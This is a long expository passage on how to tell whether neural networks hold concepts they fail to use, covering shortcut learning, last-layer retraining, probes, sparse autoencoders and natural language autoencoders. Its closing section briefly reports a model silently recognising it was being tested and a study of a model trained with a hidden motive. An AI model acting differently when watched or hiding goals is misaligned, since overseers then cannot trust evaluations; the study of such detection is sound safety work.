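Here H is the proportion of entailed pairs the network accepts, F is the proportion of non-entailed pairs it accepts, and *z* converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve. By this measure, BERT's sensitivity rose only from 1.17 to 1.35. If its sensitivity had stayed the same and it had only started accepting fewer pairs, including 77% of the entailed ones, its accuracy on the non-entailed pairs would still have risen from 28% to about 67%. The calculation is rough because it pools different constructions and training runs, but it suggests that much of the gain could be a change in bias.

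The results for individual constructions are more favourable to Min and colleagues. The next table gives the percentage of pairs that BERT classified as entailed, before the lesson and after the lesson with the largest set.

| | Entailed, before | Entailed, after | Not entailed, before | Not entailed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prepositional phrases | 100 | 86 | 59 | 11 |
| Relative clauses | 99 | 89 | 67 | 17 |
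| Conjunctions | 83 | 66 | 55 | 19 |
| Passives | 100 | 67 | 99 | 87 |

For the first three constructions, BERT rejected many more of the false conclusions and only somewhat more of the true ones. With passives, it ended up accepting false conclusions more often than true ones. Excluding passives raises the overall d′ from about 1.25 to 2.

Another of their training sets gives better evidence that BERT's sensitivity improved. It had 405 examples, about half with swapped subjects and objects and half with passives. Some of the passives were labeled "entailed", so rejecting every pair with shared words would not have worked in training. After training on this set, BERT accepted 92% of the entailed pairs in the test and 36% of the others, for a d′ of 1.76. Min and colleagues ranked this set below the one with swaps alone because they compared accuracy on the pairs that are not entailed.

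They also ran a control in which they shuffled the words of both sentences and assigned a random label. Accuracy did not reliably improve, at 26%, 19% and 35% for the three sizes. This rules out the possibility that any strange sentences would have helped, or that BERT only needed to be shown that scrambled words support no conclusion. It does not rule out a change in bias, because every swapped pair was labeled "not entailed", and random labels would not train a network to give that answer more often.

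A closer control for bias was a set of passives that all had the label "not entailed". These raised accuracy to between 36% and 45%, far less than swapping did. But BERT may have learned to favor "not entailed" only for sentences with "by", so this control isn't decisive either.

The lesson might also have taught BERT a new shortcut, rejecting the second sentence if its words come in a different order. In the examples Min and colleagues print, this rule correctly rejects every kind of false conclusion on which BERT improved greatly in the word-overlap part of the test. The rule fails for passives, because "senators", "helped" and "managers" come in the same order in both sentences. BERT also improved little on most other pairs where the order stays the same, such as "The managers near the scientist shouted" and "The scientist shouted".

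Word order can't fully explain the results, however, because BERT accepted 67% of true conclusions from passives, such as "The authors were supported by the tourists" followed by "The tourists supported the authors", although the order changes. It accepted 76% of another kind of true conclusion with a changed order, but at most 19% of the false ones. The training probably drew on some knowledge of sentence structure that BERT already had, but the results don't show that BERT began to judge entailment by who did what.

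*Think Twice* (2023) similarly found that reading-comprehension models trained directly on new datasets still relied on misleading features more than people did. A model can therefore do better under new conditions while still using a shortcut.

### Easy and hard features

Min and colleagues treated a representation as either adequate or inadequate. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) instead measures how easily a classifier can learn to extract a feature from a network's representations. The measure is the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the representations. An easily extracted feature needs few bits because a classifier soon learns to predict the labels.

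They compared this with the evidence against the shortcut, which they defined as the share of training examples where the shortcut feature occurs without the target. These examples are conflict items used for teaching.

For instance, the researchers fine-tuned models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In one dataset, the target feature was subject-verb agreement and the shortcut was a singular noun just before the verb, as in "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman". Each of the 20 datasets started with 2,000 examples. The researchers replaced between none and half of them with conflict items and recorded how many conflict items a model needed before it classified the test sentences almost perfectly.

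The easier the target was to extract relative to the shortcut, the fewer conflict items the models needed. The correlation was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another Google language model. When the target was easier to extract than the shortcut, models could learn it without any conflict items. BERT and T5 could learn every target when no shortcut competed with it, including those that otherwise needed many conflict items. A network that learns slowly from corrections may therefore be able to represent the target but have a shortcut that is easier to use.

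This makes BERT's failure on passives weaker evidence that it lacks a representation of who did what. Lovering and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers could read who did what from BERT's activations with over 90% accuracy, though that is an average over many kinds of sentence. BERT may represent the roles in a passive in a form that is harder to extract than word overlap. Min and colleagues trained BERT directly on passives, but even with 1,215 examples, accuracy on HANS passives was only 1%. Testing whether BERT would eventually learn them would take much larger training sets, and success still wouldn't show whether BERT had built a new representation or started using a faint one it already had.

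Lovering and colleagues note that they found a correlation and did not show that a feature's ease of extraction causes a model to use it. One could test this by making a feature easier to extract through additional training, then checking whether the model needs fewer conflict items.

### Retraining only the last layer

A lesson is easier to interpret if it cannot build new features. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, achieved this by freezing all of a network except its final layer. That layer computes a weighted sum,

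score = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *b*,

where each *f* is a feature from the layer below, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. They discarded the old weights and fitted new ones to a small set of examples in which the shortcut no longer predicted the answer. If the network then used the target, the frozen layers must already have contained the information needed.

One of their tests uses photographs of land birds and water birds pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. The background matches the bird in 95% of the training pictures. An image classifier trained on these got 98% right on average, but only 75% in the group where it did worst. After the researchers retrained the last layer, it got 93% right in its worst group. The next table shows the worst-group accuracy, in percent, for this task and three others.

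| Task | Shortcut | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land bird or water bird | Background | 74.9 | 92.9 |
| Blond hair or not | Gender | 46.9 | 88.3 |
| Entailment (MNLI) | Negation words | 65.9 | 74.7 |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6 | 70.1 |

Average accuracy fell by between 0.7 and 5 percentage points, and BERT also lost some accuracy in the HANS experiment. But the worst groups include some where one answer is right and some where the other is, so simply favoring one answer could not raise accuracy in all of them.

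The classifier had learned about birds even though background and bird matched in every training picture. It got only 38% right in its worst group on mismatched pictures, but 94% when the birds appeared on plain grey. Using a plain grey background resembles making a substitute unavailable in tests with children. However, the bird features may have come from an earlier stage of training, in which the classifier saw many photographs of objects.

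Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch, on pictures with a handwritten 0 or 1 in the top half and something harder to recognise in the bottom half. The networks had to classify the bottom half, but during training the digit at the top always predicted the answer. When the two halves conflicted in the test, worst-group accuracy was zero. A new last layer could still classify the bottom half with high accuracy if it showed a 7 or 9, or a coat or dress, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck. When the digit did not match the bottom half in 1% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover cars and trucks too.

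The same test can thus favour different diagnoses for similar networks. The network contained the target information for coats and dresses but did not use it, whereas it seems to have lacked at least a usable form of that information for cars and trucks. The digit had made learning one largely unnecessary.

Successfully retraining the last layer can show that the information was available, but not that the network had ever used it. Retraining also doesn't always remove the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tried the method on medical images and found that the retrained networks did better on their worst groups but remained susceptible to misleading features.

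A partial success is harder to interpret. Image classifiers tend to go by texture when texture and shape conflict. One classifier went by shape in 21% of these conflicts. Retraining its last layer on pictures with altered textures raised this to 34%, while training a whole network on such pictures produced 81%. The gap could mean that the original features contained too little information about shape, or that the last layer could not combine them correctly.

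### Abilities that ordinary prompts do not reach

An ability can also be hidden because the usual input does not activate it. *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities* (Park, Okawa and colleagues, 2024) studied this in small image generators. The networks learned to draw large red, large blue and small red circles on request. The researchers then asked for a small blue circle, which was not in the training data.

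Early in training, the networks drew something close to one of the circles they had seen. Which one depended on whether colour or size made more difference to the training pictures. After about 8,000 training steps, some networks learned to draw small blue circles, while others did not.

The researchers also saved copies of the networks during training and tried two other ways of getting a small blue circle from them. They exaggerated the colour in the request, or added the pattern for "blue" to the network's internal activations. Both methods worked consistently from about step 6,000, and neither worked before then. Since the methods involved no further training, the networks could already combine size and colour at that point, well before an ordinary request produced a small blue circle.

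This resembles the balance-scale network, where the same lesson failed at round 20 and succeeded at round 40. But McClelland and Jenkins describe a gradual build-up, while Park and colleagues think the ability appears suddenly and the network then needs more time to connect it to ordinary requests. They tested this by taking the request-processing part of a fully trained network and putting it into earlier copies of the network. The copies began to draw small blue circles at about the same point as with the other two methods.

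Sometimes a network has an ability that ordinary requests do not bring out, even after long training. In an experiment with photographs of faces, a network still did not generate women with hats on request after two million training steps, but it did generate them when its activations were changed. Park and colleagues acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple artificial pictures, but they suspect that large models have hidden abilities too.

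Fine-tuning can also hide an ability a model used to show. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) trained small language models on one task and then fine-tuned them on another, with a shortcut in the new data. Performance on the original task recovered after the researchers removed just 5 to 15 neurons. They conclude that gentle fine-tuning had added a thin "wrapper" around the old ability and left most of it intact.

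### Does reinforcement learning create abilities?

Since 2025, much of the debate about hidden abilities has concerned reinforcement learning, in which a language model generates answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Models often become much better at mathematics and programming as a result. They may have learned to reason in new ways, or they may now do more reliably what the base model, the version before this training, could already do occasionally.

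Researchers often test this by giving the base model many attempts. If it has a probability *p* of solving a problem in one attempt, the probability that at least one of *k* independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time will usually fail on a single attempt, but has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. With enough attempts, though, a model can reach the right answer by luck or faulty reasoning.

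*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applied this test to 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before reinforcement learning and right afterwards. The base model solved all 29 when given 64 attempts at each, and a single random attempt succeeded about 24% of the time. For these problems, reinforcement learning seems to have brought out an existing ability.

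Other methods can achieve something similar without any training. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) used a different procedure for choosing among a base model's possible answers, and obtained single answers about as good as those of models trained with reinforcement learning. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that fixing only the first two tokens (words or pieces of words) of a base model's response could bring its performance close to that of its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. Two tokens can hardly contain a method for solving a mathematics problem, so the model must have learned most of what it needed in pretraining. The researchers trace the effect to associations in the training data, and could make an arbitrary token trigger reasoning by substituting it for an existing cue.

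Reinforcement learning can produce new abilities too. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used a family of artificial problems that a model with four billion parameters could not solve in 128 attempts. After reinforcement learning in stages on 742 problems from the same family, the model solved all the test problems. Its consistent failure across the whole family before training makes it unlikely that it already had the ability and only became more reliable, although 128 failures on a single problem would be compatible with a success rate of up to about 2%. The model may still have had all the component skills and learned to combine them.

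The amount of training also matters. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* reports that short training mainly taught models to present their answers in the expected format. After progress seemed to stop, 2,000 more training steps raised accuracy from 30% to 41%, even under lenient marking that did not depend on format. The researchers conclude that sustained training can modestly improve reasoning.

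*The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025), a survey, found that about two-thirds of studies mainly reported better results on the first attempt, while about a third reported that models could solve more problems even when given many attempts. New abilities appeared most reliably when a program could check the answers, problems had several steps that could earn partial credit, and the base model had some ability at the task but was not already very good at it. The last condition fits the balance-scale network, which learned from opposed problems only after it had begun to respond to distance.

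Reinforcement learning also seems to favour features that are already easy to use. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) found the same preference that Lovering and colleagues saw in ordinary fine-tuning. A model that fails to acquire a concept through reinforcement learning may therefore have learned an easier feature that earned the same reward.

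### When few examples teach something new

A network can form a new representation from a few examples if the feature is easy for it to learn. Jenkins also gave the network with untrained distance connections a lesson of 16 problems, 12 of which had equal weights at unequal distances. Before the lesson, its hidden units responded almost identically to all distances. Afterward, they distinguished "farther on the left", "farther on the right" and "equal", and the network used distance when the weights were equal.

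The network's results show that learning from such problems does not prove that a learner already understood something about distance, though it seemed to when Siegler's five-year-olds learned from them. The network did have an advantage, because Jenkins had set aside some of its hidden units for distance alone. It also went through the 16 problems 40 times, for a total of 640 trials, so the number of different problems understates how much it was trained. BERT was trained on each of Min and colleagues' added examples only three times.

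Lovering and colleagues give another example, in which a small network without any pretraining received sequences of ten numbers and had to learn a target feature, while the presence of the number 2 served as a shortcut. When the target was that the sequence contained a 1, the network learned to rely on the target even if only 0.1% of the 200,000 training examples were conflict items. When the target was that the first and last numbers were the same, the network still failed with a large share of conflict items. The small number of corrections needed in the first case shows that a 1 is easy to detect, but it is not evidence of what the network knew before training.

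A lesson can also supply the method itself. Siegler's ten-year-olds could use the torque rule as soon as he told them about it, and a language model can learn from worked solutions written by a stronger model. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports evidence that such training enables models to solve problems they previously could not solve even with many attempts. Examples with only a question and the right answer provide much less information, so quick and broad improvement from them is better evidence that the model already had the ability.

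The most useful check is to give the same lesson to a network that is unlikely to have the concept. Lovering and colleagues' experiments with sentences included a simpler network that had pretrained representations of single words but no pretraining on whole sentences. With the shortcut removed, BERT and T5 learned all 20 grammatical targets, and the simpler network learned 11. The lesson alone was not enough for the other nine, so BERT and T5 must have succeeded on those partly because of their pretraining or their different design. Success on the 11 targets that all three networks learned is no evidence that BERT had those concepts before the lesson.

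## Reading a concept from a network's activations

Fine-tuning changes the network, which makes it hard to determine what it had learned beforehand. A probe is a separate classifier that reads the network's activations without changing the network. If a probe can predict from the activations which of two rows has more coins, the network contains information about number, even if its answers depend on the rows' length.

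### How a linear probe works

Suppose a vision-language model always answers that the longer row has more coins. To probe it for number, a researcher shows it a few thousand pictures of two rows and saves the activations of one layer for each picture. She labels a picture 1 if the bottom row has more coins and 0 if the top row does. Then she fits a classifier to the activations from most of the pictures and tests it on the rest.

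A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and turns the total *s* into a probability *p* that the label is 1:

*s* = *w*₁*h*₁ + *w*₂*h*₂ + … + *b*,  *p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)).

Each *h* is an activation, each *w* is its weight and *b* is a constant. Fitting the probe means adjusting the weights and the constant to make the correct labels more probable. Retraining a network's last layer, as Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson did, is essentially the same procedure, using labels from the network's own task.

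A real layer has thousands of activations, but two are enough for an example. Suppose they are 2 and 0.5 for a picture with more coins in the bottom row, and −2 and −0.5 for a picture with more in the top row. The fitted weights are 1.2 and 0.3, and the constant is 0. For the first picture, *s* = 1.2 × 2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 2.55, so the probe gives a 93% probability that the bottom row has more. For the second, *s* = −2.55 and the probability is 7%. Both answers are right, and if the probe does as well on all the held-out pictures, the researcher may think she has found a representation of number.

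### A number probe that reads length

She should first check how the coins were spaced. If the spacing was the same in every row, the longer row always had more coins, and a probe could get every picture right from the rows' lengths alone.

In this example, the first activation tracks the difference in length, and the second tracks the difference in number, but much more weakly. The fitting procedure changes each weight in proportion to the activation it multiplies, so the weight for length grows four times as fast as the weight for number. This is why they ended up at 1.2 and 0.3.

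The problem appears on conflict items. The table gives the probe's probability that the bottom row has more coins. The last column is for a second probe, which the researcher fits to equal numbers of all four kinds of picture. Length no longer predicts the label in this set, so its weight falls to 0, while the weight for number rises to, say, 5.

| Bottom row | Length activation | Number activation | First probe | Second probe |
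|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longer, more coins | 2 | 0.5 | 93% | 92% |
| Shorter, fewer coins | −2 | −0.5 | 7% | 8% |
| Longer, fewer coins | 2 | −0.5 | 90% (wrong) | 8% |
| Shorter, more coins | −2 | 0.5 | 10% (wrong) | 92% |

The first probe fails every conflict item because it learned a shortcut, just as BERT did when it predicted entailment from shared words. The network does contain information about number. If the second activation had carried none, the second probe could have done no better than chance.

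*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict whether an internal state, copied from a model's step-by-step reasoning, will let the model recover the right answer. States from early in the reasoning work more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting how early a state came. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among the states at each position, which kept the link between position and success but broke every other link. All 50 real probes beat their controls, by an average of about 0.28 with Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 with Qwen 2.5 7B, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

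### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe can also succeed by learning the task from its own training examples, with little help from what the network has learned. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a check for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They probed ELMo, a language model from 2018, for parts of speech, using 45 tags such as noun and adjective. They also gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might count as an adverb in every sentence. What ELMo has learned about grammar doesn't help with this control task, so the probe has to memorise each word's tag.

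Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity. (In the car-wash experiments, selectivity meant a different subtraction.) The table gives Hewitt and Liang's results in percentages.

| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| With a hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| With a hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

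All three probes label parts of speech equally well, but the largest can memorise nearly any set of tags, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. It also often labelled names such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined two clues, the final *s* and the signs of a proper name, into a distinction that ELMo may not represent.

Each word must keep the same random tag every time it appears. Barez and colleagues describe the method simply as giving random labels to inputs, but if a word's tag changed between occurrences, no probe could predict it in new sentences, and every probe would look selective.

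Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. A linear probe got 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, while a version of the network with untrained layers got 96.3%. Accuracy alone suggested that training had added almost nothing to the second layer. But selectivity was 31.4 there, compared with 26.0 for the first layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang attribute this to individual words being harder to recognise from the second layer, so a probe has to rely more on what ELMo encodes about their grammar.

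*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether only the probe can supply what the control task needs. Its method, which prompts the language model instead of training a separate classifier, scored 74% on random tags, only 20 points lower than on real ones. By this measure, it was the least selective probe in the study, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The activations already identify the word, which is much of what a probe needs to look up a random tag.

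Control tasks can show that a probe relies on the network, but they have a more serious limitation, which is that they can't show whether the probe reads number or length. A probe that reads length directly from the activations would do very well on evenly spaced coins and badly on random labels, so it would be highly selective. Only conflict items can show which of two correlated concepts a probe reads.

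### Measuring the effort

A probe's final accuracy also doesn't show how much training the probe needed. Lovering, Jha and colleagues account for this with a measure of how easily a feature can be extracted, which they take from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020).

Imagine a sender who has the activations and the correct labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. The sender transmits the first 0.1% of the labels without compression. Both then train identical probes on those labels, and the sender uses the probe's predictions to compress the next block. They train again on everything sent so far and continue until the receiver has all the labels. A label that the probe gave a probability of *p* costs −log₂ *p* bits. That is about 5.5 bits if the probe spreads its bets evenly over 45 tags, 1 bit if it gives the right tag a probability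 of one half, and 0.014 bits if it gives it 99%. The total, or code length, is

*L* = *t* log₂ *K* − Σ log₂ *p*(*y*ᵢ | *h*ᵢ),

where *t* is the number of labels in the first block and *K* the number of possible labels. The sum covers all later labels, with *y*ᵢ as the correct label and *h*ᵢ as the activations that go with it.

Voita and Titov repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison with a large probe, measuring both its accuracy and the number of kilobits needed to transmit the tags. On ELMo's lowest layer, which represents words without their context, the real parts of speech took 173 kilobits and the random tags took 302. The probe's accuracy was 93.7% on the real tags and 96.3% on the random ones, which alone would suggest that the layer represents random tags better than grammar. On the next layer, the real tags took 96 kilobits and the random ones 515, with accuracies of 97.5% and 91.9%.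 Without compression, the tags would have taken more than 5,000 kilobits.

Researchers still use the method, for instance in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026). A short code does not rule out a substitute such as length, since number labels take few bits to transmit whenever length predicts them. However, researchers can measure how many bits each takes by using pictures in which length does not predict number. If length takes far fewer bits than number, it is probably also easier for a network to use.

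### Why a failed probe is weak evidence

A researcher may fail to find a concept because she looked in the wrong layer. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) traced visual information through the layers of vision-language models. In one model, information about artistic style and about the function of object parts remained readable until the last layer, where it declined sharply. They suspect the last layer prioritizes producing words. A researcher who examined only that layer could have concluded that the model lacked the information.

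The network may also encode the concept in a way that a linear probe cannot read. Suppose one activation is 0 if the top row has seven coins and 1 if it has eight, and another activation does the same for the bottom row. A linear probe for "the rows are equal", with weights *w*₁ and *w*₂ and bias *b*, would have to give (0, 0) and (1, 1) positive scores and (0, 1) and (1, 0) negative scores. But each pair of scores adds up to *w*₁ + *w*₂ + 2*b*, which cannot be both positive and negative, so no weights and bias can work. The network still represents both numbers, and a separate linear probe for each row would find them.

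A more powerful probe could handle this case, but it is also more likely to construct the concept itself. When Hewitt and Liang probed ELMo for which word in a sentence each word depends on, a simple probe got 89% right and one with a hidden layer got 92%. They infer that the simple probe missed some of the information about sentence structure. However, the probe with a hidden layer also got 93% on the control task.

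Too little training data can also produce a false negative. If a layer has 4,000 activations and the researcher has 200 pictures, a linear probe can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even if they are random, and then fail on new pictures. Hewitt and Liang's probes became significantly worse at finding which word depends on which when trained on 4,000 or 400 sentences instead of about 40,000.

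Even if a researcher avoids all these problems, the network may use information through a different procedure from the probe's, as Fu and colleagues point out. A negative result is more convincing if the same kind of probe, with the same amount of data, finds the concept in another network that clearly uses it. The result still covers only the inputs the researcher chose, so the concept's absence is hard to establish, as it was with the steel blocks.

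### Decodable but not needed

A probe can detect a concept in a network's activations even if the network doesn't use that concept. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) showed this by training networks on a task for which a concept was useless and then detecting the concept with a probe.

They used sentence pairs from MNLI, the entailment collection on which others had fine-tuned BERT, but kept only the roughly 70,000 training pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense. Since tense never varied, it could not help a network decide whether one sentence entails the other. For comparison, they trained the same kinds of network on equally large samples with mixed tenses. They repeated the procedure for whether the subject was singular or plural, and again for whether the object was. The table gives the probes' accuracy for one of the networks, in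 percent, where guessing would score 50.

| Probe for | Trained on mixed sentences | Trained with the feature held constant |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5 | 78.8 |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1 | 75.5 |

The probes did almost equally well whether or not the feature varied in training. Most of the information about tense came from the networks' initial word representations, which had been trained earlier on other text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random representations instead, the tense probes scored only about 63% on the same kind of network, but their scores still hardly differed between the two training sets.

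The networks may therefore have kept information that had been useful in the earlier training. A second experiment ruled out this explanation. The researchers trained networks on strings of letters, where one string entailed another if both began with the same letter, and inserted the letter *c* into half the strings at random. A probe could predict well above chance whether a string contained a *c*, although the networks had never needed this information. Networks with fewer units kept less of it and did the main task just as well.

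These networks were small and of older designs, but one counterexample is enough to show that a network doesn't necessarily use information that a probe can decode from it. If a concept is defined as a representation that can guide behaviour, a successful probe is evidence for only part of the definition. To check the rest, researchers have to remove or add the concept and see whether the network's answers change.

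Ravichander and colleagues say that a negative probing result can mean more than a positive one. This is true if the question is what a network relies on, because a network cannot rely on information it lacks. But the probe must have been good enough to find the information if it was there.

### What vision-language models fail to use

Probes are most relevant to misapplied concepts when the activations contain the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Fu and colleagues looked for such cases in open-source vision-language models. In these models, a vision encoder turns the picture into activations, a projector converts them into a form the language model can use, and the language model writes the answer.

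In one task, a picture has a dot on part of an object, and a second picture has four dots labelled A to D. The model must say which of the four marks the corresponding part. To read the answer from the vision encoder, the researchers compared its activations at the first dot with those at each of the four and chose the most similar. Most of their tasks used comparisons like this, with no trained probe that could have learned the task itself. The exception was judging which of two objects is closer, for which they trained a network on top of the encoder to estimate depth.

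The table gives the percentage of correct answers with the DINOv2 encoder. The last column is for the whole model when given a blank image.

| Task | Options | Read from the encoder | Whole model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corresponding parts of objects | 4 | 53.6 | 22.5 | 29.8 |
| Same point in two views of a scene | 4 | 81.9 | 17.0 | 25.1 |
| Parts with the same function | 4 | 41.1 | 15.5 | 15.4 |
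| Which object is closer | 2 | 88.7 | 65.3 | 59.7 |
| Matching artistic style | 2 | 67.5 | 53.0 | 44.6 |
| Odd one out among 3D objects | 3 or 4 | 59.8 | 31.5 | 31.1 |

The whole models did much worse than their encoders, and the distribution of their answers was similar with and without a picture. The researchers could still read the information from the projector and from most layers of the language model, so it had not been lost along the way. Adding up to ten trainable vectors to the prompt, which can work like a better instruction, helped only slightly. Fu and colleagues then fine-tuned each of the three parts separately on 5,000 examples, adjusting the same number of weights each time. For most tasks, fine-tuning the language model produced the largest improvement.

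The encoder's output contained the visual information needed for the answer, but the language model mostly failed to use it. It is less clear whether the language model had the relevant concept. The researchers' own procedure produced the answer from the encoder's output by comparing the dots and picking the best match. The language model may have had no way to make such comparisons before fine-tuning.

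Newer work supports the idea that these models neglect usable evidence. In *Seeing but Not Believing*, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the attention in a model's deep layers to find the parts of a picture that matter for the question. Highlighting those parts consistently improved accuracy in several families of models, without any training. However, *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations* (2025) reports that the language part of three models could largely make up for visual representations that researchers had deliberately weakened, so the language model is not always the weak part.

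### Facts a model never produces

Language models also contain facts that they fail to give when asked. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) tested three models with seven to nine billion parameters on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question, had another language model grade them, and added the correct answer if it was not among them.

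They then scored each answer in several ways. Some scores used only the model's outputs, such as the probability of generating the answer, or of replying "True" when asked whether it was correct. Another came from a linear probe that read the activations while the model processed the question and the answer. The researchers had trained this probe on other questions to separate right answers from wrong ones. Their measure of knowledge is

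*K* = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. BMW also makes an engine called the B58. The table gives the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Probability of generating it | Probability of "True" | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (right) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
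| Volvo (right) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| *K* | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The model would usually answer "BMW", but the probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones. This counts as "perfect knowledge" because *K* measures only ranking, although the probe gives even its top-ranked answer less than a 50% chance of being right.

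Across all questions, *K* was on average 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on outputs. The gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. Asking a model whether an answer was true revealed more knowledge than measuring how likely it was to generate that answer, especially in Llama. Changing the task thus revealed part of what the models knew, as it did with children.

For 9% of questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking of one right and four wrong answers puts the right one first a fifth of the time. They still show that even 1,000 failed attempts do not prove that the information is missing from a model.

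The probe could have learned to recognise answers that the model was likely to give, rather than correct ones, because the right answers in its training set were the model's preferred ones and the wrong answers came from more random sampling. But it ranked answers better than the generation probability did and favoured answers that the model never gave, which a probe relying on that shortcut should not do.

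Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 sampled answers improved the models' accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% when they answered normally to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers always included the correct answer among the candidates. Perfect selection from the sampled answers alone could have reached 44.3%, so the probe often failed to select a correct answer when the samples included one.

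### Finding concepts without labels

A researcher who trains a probe must already suspect which concept the network uses. Sparse autoencoders can suggest candidates. They are a form of what Anthropic's *Unlocking AI understanding* calls dictionary learning, a way to find out how a model represents concepts such as "friendship", "screwdrivers" or "Paris".

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to copy another network's activations by way of a large set of features. It first computes the features *f* from the activations *h*, then computes a reconstruction *ĥ* from the features:

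*f* = max(0, *Wh* + *c*),  *ĥ* = *Df* + *d*,

where *W* and *D* are tables of weights and *c* and *d* are constants. Training reduces the quantity

‖*h* − *ĥ*‖² + λ(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …).

The first part is the copying error. The second part penalises active features, so the autoencoder learns to describe each set of activations with only a few features. λ sets the strength of the penalty. Researchers then name a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly. They used this method to find the Golden Gate Bridge pattern in Claude 3 Sonnet.

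Because the autoencoder never receives labels for number, it cannot learn to predict them as a probe can. But people still have to interpret its features. A feature that is most active for long rows with many coins could stand for length or number, and only pictures in which length and number vary separately can show which. The lack of a number feature would be only weak evidence that the network lacks the concept, since the network's information about number may be spread over several features or lost in the copying error.

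Some researchers have become less ambitious about such methods. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind has moved from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks towards solving specific safety problems. The team had earlier published negative results for sparse autoencoders on practical tasks. Other researchers are still developing sparse autoencoders. Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) describe a version in the June issue of *Circuits Updates* that averages over a whole turn of a conversation.

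The Jacobian lens, a newer tool from Anthropic, also needs no labels. A Jacobian is a table of how much each output of a computation would change if each input changed slightly. The lens averages many such tables to translate a middle layer's activations into words. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in the October issue of *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text add a lot of noise to this average. Their improved version groups similar activations, computes an average for each group and mostly discards the groups that give poor readings. This version shows the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably. Because the lens is built from how activations affect later computation, its readings should reflect what the model can use better than a probe's correlations do. The average may still be a poor guide to any particular input.

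### Turning activations into sentences

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced a method that describes activations in ordinary sentences. It uses two more copies of the language model under study. One learns to turn activations into text, and the other learns to reconstruct the activations from the text alone. Training rewards both for accurate reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, for example, the text indicated that the model had settled on "rabbit" as the rhyme before reaching the end of the line.

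The descriptions can mention concepts that nobody thought to look for. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while programming, 16% of the time they contained signs that the model recognised it was being tested, although its own writing never mentioned this. The figure was 26% for problems from a popular programming benchmark and under 1% for real conversations.

Anthropic also trained a model to have a hidden motive and had automated investigators look for it. Without access to the data used to instil the motive, the investigators found it in 12% to 15% of attempts with the new method and in less than 3% with other tools.

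The descriptions can be wrong, however. One included the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which did not appear in the text the model had read. People can catch such an error by checking the text, but they cannot check a claim about the model's reasoning that way. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes and try to confirm them by other methods. The tool also takes a lot of computation, because it writes hundreds of tokens for each set of activations.

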